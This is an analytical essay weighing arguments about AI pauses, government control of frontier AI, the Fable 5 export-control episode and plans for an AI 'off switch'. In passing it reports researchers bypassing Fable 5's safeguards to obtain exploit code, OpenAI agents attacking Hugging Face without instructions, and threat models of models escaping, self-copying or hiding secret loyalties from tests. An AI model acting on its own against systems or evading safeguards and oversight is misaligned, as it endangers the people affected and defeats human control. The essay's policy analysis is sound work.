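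The critic expected national security officials to strongly oppose an American-only pause, and the president to either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht found this too convenient, because the officials would have to be too weak or too uninterested to block the pause, yet strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats worked on a treaty. He also doubted there would be a veto, because he couldn't picture campaigners persuading 60 senators, the number usually needed to pass a bill, but not the president.

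The November elections made that easier to picture, because a bill could reach 60 votes in the new Senate with four Republicans but would need eleven to override a veto. This doesn't mean the data-centre bill would pass. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours of its introduction, according to Leicht. A veto would prevent a flawed national pause, but it wouldn't produce an international one. The president would have to want a treaty, and the critic gives no good reason why disliking a national pause would lead him to want one.

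The critic's other reason is better. Stopping AI is a huge demand, so the political will for it would mostly come from a widespread belief that AI will otherwise replace humanity, and people who believe that will want an international pause. This seems right for a complete stop, but a ban on new data centres is a much smaller demand, and anger about jobs and electricity bills might be enough to pass it.

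They also disagree about what a compromise would contain. The critic thinks a second-best pause would probably control computing power through mechanisms built into chips, if people worried about catastrophe have any influence. Leicht answered that this is hard, takes a long time to set up, and isn't needed to satisfy people with more ordinary complaints about AI. The estimate of two to five years in MIRI's draft supports him on the timing.

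### From a bad pause to a bad campaign

The last step in Leicht's argument is that campaigning for a pause can do harm even if no pause follows. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or the push for one, could go wrong. The table sorts them by what has to happen first.

| What happens first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| People campaign for a pause | No catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings. Countries notice AI's strategic importance and compete harder. Some campaigners become extreme or violent. AI companies and experts close ranks and push safety researchers aside. |
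| Governments adopt a flawed pause | It comes too early, and people are less willing to pause again. Rules add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work moves underground or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security shifts AI into the military. Countries cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. An overhang builds up. |
| The pause holds | The economy shrinks and people become more hostile to each other. Dangers that better AI might have reduced last longer. Governments build a strong apparatus of control. A temporary stop becomes permanent. |

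Bostrom calls these "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, and he allows that even an unsuccessful campaign might bring more money for safety research. One reader objected that many of the entries describe a pause that failed, which is no argument for going faster. The objection is fair for the middle row. But Leicht claims that campaigners will get a failed pause, so saying that a successful one would be different doesn't help them much. The same reader thought a pause might have come too early in 2023, but that this was unlikely in 2026.

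Some flawed pauses avoid most of the listed problems. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. He thinks the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were equally advanced, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. This would be much more limited than MIRI's halt, but unlike the data-centre bill, it would include China, the most important rival.

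Bostrom is warier of a national moratorium, especially one that grows out of a general movement against AI. He fears that such a movement would make superintelligence taboo and keep the pause in place too long, while Leicht fears that it would settle for a pause too weak to work.

The critic mainly objects that the last step requires campaigners to have a very particular amount of influence, enough to bring about a pause but too little to shape it. Leicht replied that bringing about a pause and shaping it take different kinds of influence. A small group can help make an idea popular and still fail to persuade its allies to accept something as demanding as a treaty. This seems right, and it makes the outcome he fears less of a coincidence than the critic suggests.

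But Leicht agreed that the movement against AI will exist whether or not people worried about catastrophe join it. The critic added that pausing is such an obvious idea that the movement would probably have adopted it without their help. As in the earlier decision model, campaigners are responsible only for the difference they make. If they turn a losing coalition into a winning one and get nothing in return, Leicht is right to want them to stay away. If the coalition would have won anyway, and they persuade it to add limits on internal use or to wait for China, they have made a bad pause better. The critic wants them to join the movement and influence it, while Leicht thinks they couldn't change it enough to matter. No bill to pause AI has come close enough to passing to settle the question.

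## The argument that government power without a halt is worse than none

Leicht's case against a flawed pause applies only if Congress passes one. The other version of the "worst of both worlds" argument requires only that the government take control of frontier AI and keep building it. People who fear catastrophe would then have helped strengthen the state without making anyone safer.

The argument has four premises:

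1. Partial measures give governments control over frontier AI.
2. Governments want the military and political advantages that AI offers.
3. They therefore restrict other people's AI and keep building.
4. The result adds concentrated power to safety problems that nobody has solved, and is worse than no intervention.

The first premise holds for a power to block training but not for disclosure rules. Hardly anyone doubts that governments want military advantages. But a government that can stop a company might also decide to stop building AI itself, so the claim that it would keep building needs evidence. The claim that the result would be worse than no intervention also needs evidence, because government control might make AI somewhat safer.

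### Weighing concentrated power against loss of control

AI could remove one of the main limits on a leader's power. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader, build systems with secret loyalties that security tests don't detect, or restrict the best AI for planning and cyberattacks to a small circle.

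Nobody knows how likely this is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) guesses there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. On these guesses, a stronger government would make a company takeover less likely but increase the larger risk of a takeover involving a head of government.

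Concentrated power only matters in futures where people keep control of AI. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose government power raises the chance of a takeover by a small group from 20% to 30% in those futures. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20% without government power would put the chance of a good future at 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Government power would have to cut the chance of losing control to about 8.6% to keep the chance of a good future the same. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 90% would put the chance of a good future at only 8%, and a cut to about 88.6% would be enough to keep it there.

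The argument should therefore worry optimists about alignment much more than it worries MIRI, unless government power does almost nothing to prevent a loss of control. MIRI's researchers think government power would do roughly that little if the United States raced to build superintelligence.

### MIRI's case against a national project

Barnett and Scher base their US national project on ideas from Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. For it to succeed, they think the government would have to:

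- stay ahead of other countries;
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists;
- avoid a war;
- keep making progress despite possible limits on hardware or software;
- avoid building misaligned systems that escape control;
- turn its lead in AI into decisive superiority over everyone else;
- prevent anyone inside the government from using the project to seize power.

They don't give odds. If each task had a 90% chance of success and the seven were independent, the whole project would have about a 48% chance. In practice the tasks affect one another. A bigger lead would leave more time for safety work, for example, but it might also make a rival more willing to attack before it was too late.

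Barnett and Scher accept that a national project would have some advantages over private companies, since the government could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. But government control doesn't solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, and a race leaves less time to solve it.

They give loss of control the same rating under a national project as under light touch, but the ratings are too coarse to settle the question. Two risks can both be rated "high" even if one is several percentage points lower than the other, and the pessimist in the example needed a reduction of only 1.4 points. Merging rival companies into one project might reduce the risk by that much by ending the race between them, though it could easily make the race with China worse.

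Barnett and Scher also doubt that governments would stay out of AI for long. They have seen no credible account of how the light-touch approach would remain stable, and they expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. This weakens the argument that government power without a halt is worse than none, because if governments are going to take more control anyway, campaigners can influence how they do so but can't keep them out.

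### How security policy consolidates control

Leicht agrees that more control is coming. *Locked Down* (August 2026) describes how the United States could reach something close to a national project without anyone planning it. He calls the process "securitisation", which he defined earlier, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, as moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones.

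Officials reasonably ask whether someone could get round a model's safeguards, whether a rival could copy the model's abilities by studying its answers, or whether thieves could steal it from a badly protected data centre. Companies can honestly answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time. That isn't good enough for an intelligence official, so each question tends to lead to another restriction.

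Leicht thinks the early steps have already happened. The administration let companies know that it wanted a say in security decisions, and they went along even though no law required them to. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its restricted models and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 series.

An executive order of 2 June then made the arrangement more formal. Companies would voluntarily show certain models to the government before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a secret threshold determines which models, and Leicht says the National Security Agency (NSA) has the job of defining them. Once officials have four weeks to examine a model, he expects them to discover that they can delay its release by testing slowly. In the last stage, a president could use existing laws on arms exports, civilian exports and defence production to turn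 a private company into something like a government body.

He expects officials to overreach at each step, then back down partway when people protest, keeping some of the new control. AI could also make that control permanent. A government with the best systems could use them to watch chips and competing research, and to stay ahead of everyone else.

His evidence is good for the early steps and thin for the last, which he mostly leaves to the reader's imagination. Since he wrote, the administration has also done something that doesn't fit the pattern very well. The White House Accord of September left audits to the companies and their boards, with no role for the intelligence agencies. Leicht had noticed that some officials would rather not be responsible for every strange new risk, and he wanted to give them alternatives:

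- Civilian agencies should stay involved, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Secrecy rules would otherwise leave only intelligence agencies with the information needed to make decisions.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, including people who work where AI companies and the defence industry meet.
- An independent body should investigate accidents. His model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but cannot regulate.
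- Congress should pass a modest law soon. He favours the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and warns that laws written in a crisis, such as the PATRIOT Act, often give the executive more power.
- Outside evaluators should become better at testing AI than the NSA, so that nobody can claim only the government has the expertise.

He calls such measures small and insufficient, and doesn't expect them to stop securitisation. But they reverse the argument's opening premise, because he thinks the executive gains control when Congress does so little, and some partial measures would reduce that control.

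### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Leicht's main example is also the best test of the argument so far. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general release with filters to block dangerous requests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
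| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes it. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company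 could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off every user.

Lutnick cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He didn't say why these models needed controls, and the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written without access to the letter, identified an export-control act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was also the first known use of American export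 controls on a particular frontier model.

The concern apparently came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but at the time the government had given it only verbal evidence.

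The controls ended after negotiation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about new ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

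This gives some support to the claim that governments restrict other people's AI and keep the benefits. The first users to get access back were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and they got the version with fewer safeguards. The government also got earlier access to future models. The order restricted who could use the two models but didn't limit the training of new ones, so it did very little to reduce the danger of losing control.

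But the government lifted the controls within three weeks, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5. Anthropic kept its models and its business. The case also offers little support for the claim that government power comes from partial measures, since Lutnick acted under export laws that had nothing to do with AI safety campaigns. He could still have sent the letter if every proposal for audits or licensing had been defeated.

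### What the Defense Department wanted

An earlier dispute, which Dean Ball described to Yascha Mounk, shows more about what governments want from AI. Ball is a former White House adviser who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2024 Anthropic signed a contract that let the Defense Department use Claude for classified work, with restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in 2025 and kept the restrictions, but a senior defence official later decided they were too onerous.

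The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk in early 2026. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for contractors tied to foreign adversaries.

"All lawful purposes" covers more than it seems to. Ball explained that officials can often buy personal data from commercial sellers, and that analysing it doesn't count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws. The cost of analysis protected most people, because no agency would pay an analyst to follow an ordinary family's movements. Millions of AI agents could do it for almost nothing, without any change in the law.

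The department, too, made a serious point when it argued that a private company can't dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency, and many people would prefer elected officials to make that decision. But instead of just cancelling the contract, the government punished the company for refusing, which is fairly strong evidence that at least one department wants AI with few conditions attached. The dispute was about using existing models, though, so it doesn't show that the government would ignore a clear warning about building a more dangerous one.

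### A precedent, or arbitrary power

Some campaigners for a halt welcomed the Fable order. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts the programme Doom Debates, said people could no longer tell him it was impossible to imagine the government stopping an AI company. That precedent mattered more to him than the government's reasons. He called the order itself a "clown show" done for bad motives, with no thought of China or a treaty.

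Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, also supported the crackdown, according to a chapter heading in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She told him that society should deal with AI danger "through elected governments, through democracy, through diplomacy". She compares the ambitions of people at the AI companies to a coup against everyone on Earth, and on that view, leaving the companies alone also concentrates power.

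Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts who interviewed Shapira about Fable, worried about the lack of rules. He called the order "a little bit of a small tyranny" and cited Ball among those who thought such regulation looked selective, almost vengeful. Ball had been making related criticisms since before the order. He wrote in *2023*, a piece from March 2026, that the government's recent actions against the AI industry had confirmed many of his fears.

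Ball opposes more orderly forms of control too. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses, and that both the industry and its opponents would pressure the licensing body. He opposes nationalising the companies partly because up to half of their research staff are foreign. That figure suggests how disruptive Lutnick's order could have been if it had lasted, for safety researchers as much as anyone. Shapira's interview with Elmore lists Ball under OpenAI, so he may now have an interest in how the government treats such companies. He does want some oversight, however, and would have private organisations check the industry's safety claims.

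The order showed that an American official can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. This partly supports Shapira's position, but a halt would also need an international agreement and limits on research, and the order included neither. The case that the order was arbitrary is stronger, since the government gave no public reasons, set no end date and applied it to one company that it was already fighting. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which is some evidence against a simple vendetta.

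### Whether a halt needs more dangerous powers

A halt would need much more government power than the Fable order did, so Belrose feared that even a successful halt could lead to permanent tyranny.

Another opponent of a long pause made the argument in more detail in 2023, estimating a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. The writer argued that governments would keep extending a temporary pause because nobody can prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. Any country that broke the pause could become extremely rich, and governments have failed to stop even tax havens. Making every country comply for decades would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

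The writer, like Hanson, argued that falling costs would make the task harder each year. The writer thought developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023 and is also the main cap in MIRI's draft. If computing prices halve every two and a half years and better methods halve the operations needed every nine months, the same training would cost about $6 after ten years. The nine-month figure comes from research on computer vision and is very uncertain, so the $6 is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why the writer expected governments to suppress research, with a police force watching what we now treat as free speech.

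The writer accepted that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but objected that the arguments for catastrophe were still abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. This objection was easier to make in 2023, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions.

A forum dialogue from August 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, puts more weight on cheating and political opportunism. In it, antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, argues that an AI project is useful even when it is secret, whereas a weapon of mass destruction is useful mainly as a visible threat. Governments and individuals hungry for power would therefore have strong reasons to cheat, and antra doubts that a ban on training could last more than three or four years without defectors. Antra also argues that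 professional politicians would exploit the public's fear and rewrite any careful plan. The dialogue's author, who began as an advocate of pausing, ended it more cautious but still thought that a plan prepared in advance could work.

Antra's alternative involves quickly moving power to AI systems, or to combinations of AI and people, that make better decisions than humans do. This would alarm many people who fear tyranny, but they can reject that outcome and still accept the practical warnings about cheating and capture.

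MIRI replies that a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarianism than its proposed agreement. The strongest reason to agree is that the governments enforcing a halt would also have to stop improving their own AI. In Leicht's account, a government can make its control permanent because its AI keeps getting better. Under a halt it would have inspectors and today's models, which might be enough for an oppressive state but probably not for one that nobody could ever overthrow.

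The agreement also leaves much of the verification to American and Chinese intelligence services, which makes a single world police force less likely and gives each government a rival with good reason to catch it cheating. But a rival's spies look for secret data centres and have little reason to protect the other country's citizens from their own government. Both governments could use the agreement to justify watching researchers in their own countries. Ball's point about cheap surveillance also applies to models that stay in use under a halt.

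The strength of MIRI's reply therefore depends on what a halt is compared with. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of lock-in as lower under a halt than under a national project, but the same as under light touch. If light touch can't last, as they believe, the comparison with a national project matters more, which makes MIRI's reply fairly strong. Someone who thinks companies could continue for decades under modest rules has good reason to find a halt more threatening.

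### Safeguards that would weaken the argument

Courts are the most familiar safeguard against arbitrary power, but they can be slow. When Anthropic sued over the Defense Department's campaign against it, a federal appeals court refused in April to pause the supply-chain label, though another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, News Ghana reports. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, probably too short a time for a full hearing. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

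A court can do more if the law specifies what officials have to prove. Under the transparent, fact-based process Anthropic has asked for, Lutnick would have had to produce evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors. Some of that evidence might have to stay secret, but a judge or a small group of cleared evaluators could still examine it.

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, suit emergency orders better than they suit a halt. Lutnick's restriction would have been much less worrying if it had expired after two weeks unless he published his reasons. A halt that expired automatically might end before researchers had solved the safety problems. Legislators could put end dates on the more intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers, and keep the limit on training in place. They might renew those powers out of habit, but they would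 have to do so in public.

Shared oversight would make it harder for any one agency to hide or invent a danger. Besides Leicht's outside evaluators and civilian agencies, Forethought recommends giving several bodies access to frontier systems and checking them for secret loyalties. These measures help little if officials can ignore what the overseers find. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* argues that transparency rules last only as long as the institutions that receive the information, and points to the government's treatment of Anthropic as a sign of strain.

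Limits on the government's own use of AI would weaken the argument most, because they address its central claim that governments restrict others' AI work while continuing their own. Anthropic tried to set such limits by contract, and the Defense Department retaliated. A statute would be harder to override than a contract. It could restrict the government's analysis of purchased data about Americans and apply the same capability thresholds to military and intelligence projects as to companies. Most of the partial measures now being discussed apply only to companies. If Congress gave an agency power to block private models but exempted the government's own, the result would be much like the one predicted in the argument.

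## Whether partial measures build the means to stop

Officials would have to find AI chips before they could switch them off, so a halt would need some of the same powers that could help a government oppress people. This need gives supporters of a halt a practical reason to back certain partial measures, even ones that do little for safety by themselves. A law that only slows AI down might leave behind trained inspectors, chip records and a working arrangement with China, all of which a later halt could use.

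### What an off switch consists of

MIRI's "off switch" has several parts. If an American president decided tomorrow that nobody should train a stronger model, officials would need a list of every large cluster of AI chips, a way to tell whether the chips were training a model or only running one, legal authority to order a halt, and evidence that China was stopping too. They have only parts of this today. They could find the large data centres, but the tools for checking what the chips are doing are barely past the prototype stage.

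Building an off switch costs much less than using it, since companies could keep training and selling models while it is being built. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) address people who worry about slowing innovation and defend a similar approach. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. But by then, the off switch may no longer work.

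### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, tries to work out how that could happen. He starts with the halt in MIRI's draft treaty, asks what it needs to work, and looks for developments that would make each requirement harder or impossible to meet. He finds 15, then judges how hard each would be to reverse and which of the others it could cause or make worse.

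| Area | What could go wrong | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or chip production spreads to many more places | Difficult |
| | Someone finds a way to defeat the monitoring | Reversible |
| Training limits | Developers train large models across many small clusters, or restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| | Better methods or a new kind of AI need far less computing | Almost impossible |
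| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, releases it, or lets out one that can run and copy itself without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes, for example through a war | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain influence, countries refuse inspections, or leaders won't enforce the rules | Reversible |

These are the judgements of one researcher, who gives no probabilities and works for the organisation that wants the halt. A different design for a halt would also produce a somewhat different list.

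Training a dangerous model is the development that matters most. Eight of the other 14 developments could directly lead to it, and Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model. Its owner could promise to delete it, but other countries couldn't be sure that no copies survived. The largest openly available models fill only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters.

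Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help build one that would, or be modified to do either. He thinks existing models don't meet this definition, though the growing use of AI in AI research puts that in doubt.

Better training methods are a second serious problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The 16 chips that MIRI's plan would leave unmonitored need two years to reach the plan's main training cap. After a year of progress, they could produce an equally capable model in about eight months at the slow rate or 12 days at the fast rate.

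Nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to act early. Winter and Bullock could probably accept much of what he recommends, because he also wants to build the capacity to halt AI development before anyone uses it. But even with that capacity in place, including inspectors, governments will lose the option to halt if companies train a dangerous model while officials wait for proof that they should intervene.

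Three of the four problems that Barnett considers reversible are political. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections in the START treaties despite deep distrust. A frightening incident could change leaders' minds about AI within weeks, but they couldn't produce a reliable record of the world's AI chips that quickly. This is a good reason to build the technical parts of an off switch before there is political support for using it.

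### Which measures a halt could reuse

Barnett claims that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow AI development, steer it or halt it. If a law requires companies to use a particular safety technique in training, inspectors have to see what the companies are training. If two rival countries agree to a speed limit, each needs proof that the other is keeping to it. In both cases officials need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, as they would under a halt.

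He makes an exception for governments that will accept much less certainty. A system that relies mainly on lawsuits, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety policies, doesn't need comprehensive monitoring of training, so it wouldn't build much that a halt could use.

The table applies this reasoning to the main proposals.

| Measure | Could a halt reuse it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
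| Chip tracking | Yes | A halt has to find the same chips, and smuggled ones may leave no records |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes | Inspectors who can check how a company trains a model can also check that it has stopped |
| International verification | Yes | Rivals need similar proof for a speed limit and for a halt |
| Controls on chip-making machines | Yes | They keep the number of factories small enough to watch |
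| Capability tests and embedded evaluators | Partly | They help officials decide when to stop, but don't reveal hidden projects |
| Power to block a model | Partly | It provides legal authority at home, but not the means to find a model that a company conceals |
| Waiting periods | Only if inspectors enforce them | Checking how companies use AI internally is useful practice for a halt, while a company's promise to wait leaves nothing behind |
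| Published safety plans | No | The company chooses what to say, and officials gain no independent way to check it |
| Voluntary audits | Very little | The auditor sees one company's safety controls and can't look for undeclared chips |
| Liability | No | Courts act after the harm and don't need to monitor anyone's chips |

A measure marked "no" can still be useful, and Barnett himself recommends compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection. But the measures that have got furthest in the United States are mostly near the bottom of the table. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and the White House Accord on voluntary audits. A campaigner who supports these laws mainly as steps towards a halt is probably overrating them, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

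Barnett's proposals would go further. New chips would carry tamper-resistant mechanisms that report their location, and would work only while they kept reporting it. Governments would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead. He says the costs today would be relatively small. A university that wants to own its chips might disagree, but the costs are certainly small compared with those of a halt.

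Even the most useful partial measures would not build all the means to enforce a halt. MIRI's proposed halt also restricts research, but a government can enforce a speed limit on large training runs without interviewing researchers or banning papers. The monitoring that both slowing and halting need is mostly of chips.

### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for slowing AI through such monitoring. The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that, in the scenario, the American and Chinese governments hurriedly reach a crude stopgap deal and then build a sturdier system from it.

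*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists four principles:

- **Buy time.** The agreement prohibits a sudden acceleration driven by automated AI research.
- **Make research public.** Frontier training centres publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project builds an overwhelming lead.
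- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the chips built since it began are destroyed, possibly by kill switches that the rival country controls.

Publishing the research would let outside scientists look for hidden biases and dangerous practices, and would make the agreement easier to enforce. It would also reduce the reward for racing, since a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself. But nobody can take back a published method. If researchers found a way to train powerful AI on a few chips, everyone would have it, including people outside the agreement. The plan tries to limit this danger by having most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than from new methods.

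Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the aim as a "trustless" deal, in which neither side could cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that governments may be unwilling to expose their data centres even if it is possible to see them. He is especially doubtful about a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them. He argues that in a crisis, each government might feel pressure to strike or seize the other's data centres before it lost its own. The threat of destruction would discourage deliberate cheating, but a false alarm could wreck the agreement.

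The plan's creators see only a 3 to 15 percent chance that governments will adopt it, according to Timewell (2026), a company's guide to the scenario. They put the chance of "Plan D", in which the race continues, at 25 to 50 percent.

### Whether a halt is only a few steps further

Supporters of Plan A and of MIRI's agreement compared the two in an online discussion of the MIRI draft, apparently before Plan A was finished. Thomas Larsen appears to have written the main defence of Plan A, and a supporter of a shutdown argued against him. Larsen is one of the scenario's six named authors, according to a forum post about the AI Futures Project.

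The shutdown supporter said nobody expects governments to adopt either plan all at once. Governments would start with whatever cooperation they could get, do the easy things first and build momentum. By the time they had put all of Plan A in place, a shutdown would be only two or three steps further, and it would be strange to think those steps especially hard. On this view, the plans differ mainly in what governments do once they have the race under control.

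The two camps' early steps overlap, so both could support many of the same bills for the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends that the American government improve its understanding of AI and prepare to coordinate with adversaries. Barnett similarly recommends tracking AI capabilities and sharing information with China.

Larsen mostly accepted this. He thought a shutdown was probably a bit harder to achieve politically, but he wasn't sure, because Plan A involves automating large parts of the economy and a shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general. His main objection was that a shutdown would have to last too long. His team had run several war games of this sort of agreement, and the agreement often broke down. He didn't describe how, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the results. They are evidence against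 Plan A too, since it has to hold for about ten years, but stronger evidence against a shutdown that has to hold for thirty.

The situation each plan would leave behind if it failed is at least as important. Suppose both failed after eight years. Under the shutdown, the strongest models might be little better than today's, and safety researchers would have had only those to study. Under Plan A, researchers would have worked with far stronger systems, but a new race would start much closer to superintelligence. Destroying the new chips would slow that race, but the models and published methods would remain.

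This also weakens the claim that a shutdown is only a few steps further. The claim is persuasive about institutions, because the inspectors, chip records and treaty would already exist, but the technology would have changed. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI would match top human experts at almost all tasks by about 2035. Those systems would surely be able to help build more dangerous ones, so they would already be dangerous on Barnett's definition, and a shutdown would have to control how people ran them as well as what they trained. Moving from Plan A to a shutdown would therefore be fairly easy in the plan's first years and much harder later.

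### Whether safety research needs stronger AI

Plan A's supporters accept this risk because they want stronger AI for safety research. Larsen argued that this research needs money, talent and computing power as well as time, and that smarter AI systems would be useful both as assistants and as subjects for experiments.

People who doubt Plan A share MIRI's worry that systems good enough for this work would be too dangerous. Larsen thought people could plausibly get very valuable work out of moderately superhuman systems under tight controls, at least in some fields, but he wasn't confident. If they couldn't, Plan A's fallback would be to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could solve the problem.

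Another participant suggested bringing the two plans closer by letting safety researchers ask the international body to approve experiments that need a lot of computing power. MIRI's agreement could allow these as exceptions, while Plan A treats such work as a normal part of the agreement. The exceptions might be enough if researchers can learn most of what they need from fairly weak models, but nobody knows whether they can. A member of the AI Futures Project also concedes that AI may not become good enough at philosophy by default to take over the hardest decisions. Plan A would mostly address this by giving many people years of access to roughly human-level systems, in the hope that they make progress.

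### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the fullest case for building an off switch that governments might never use. Joe Carlsmith published it on 19 March 2026. He works at Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself.

Carlsmith starts from the fact that safety work takes time. He argues that someone who admits humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, but opposes any means of doing so, is in effect planning to die if slowing down proves necessary. He thinks a wiser civilisation would be using a good deal of restraint, and that ours should at least be able to do so if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

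He also thinks people are too quick to assume that rival countries must race. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if both go slowly, it is 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so being able to check on a rival could be enough to change the outcome. This only works if both governments believe in the danger, because one that thinks the risk is close to zero would rush anyway.

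Carlsmith doubts that restraint could last for decades, because algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but automated research could speed it up.

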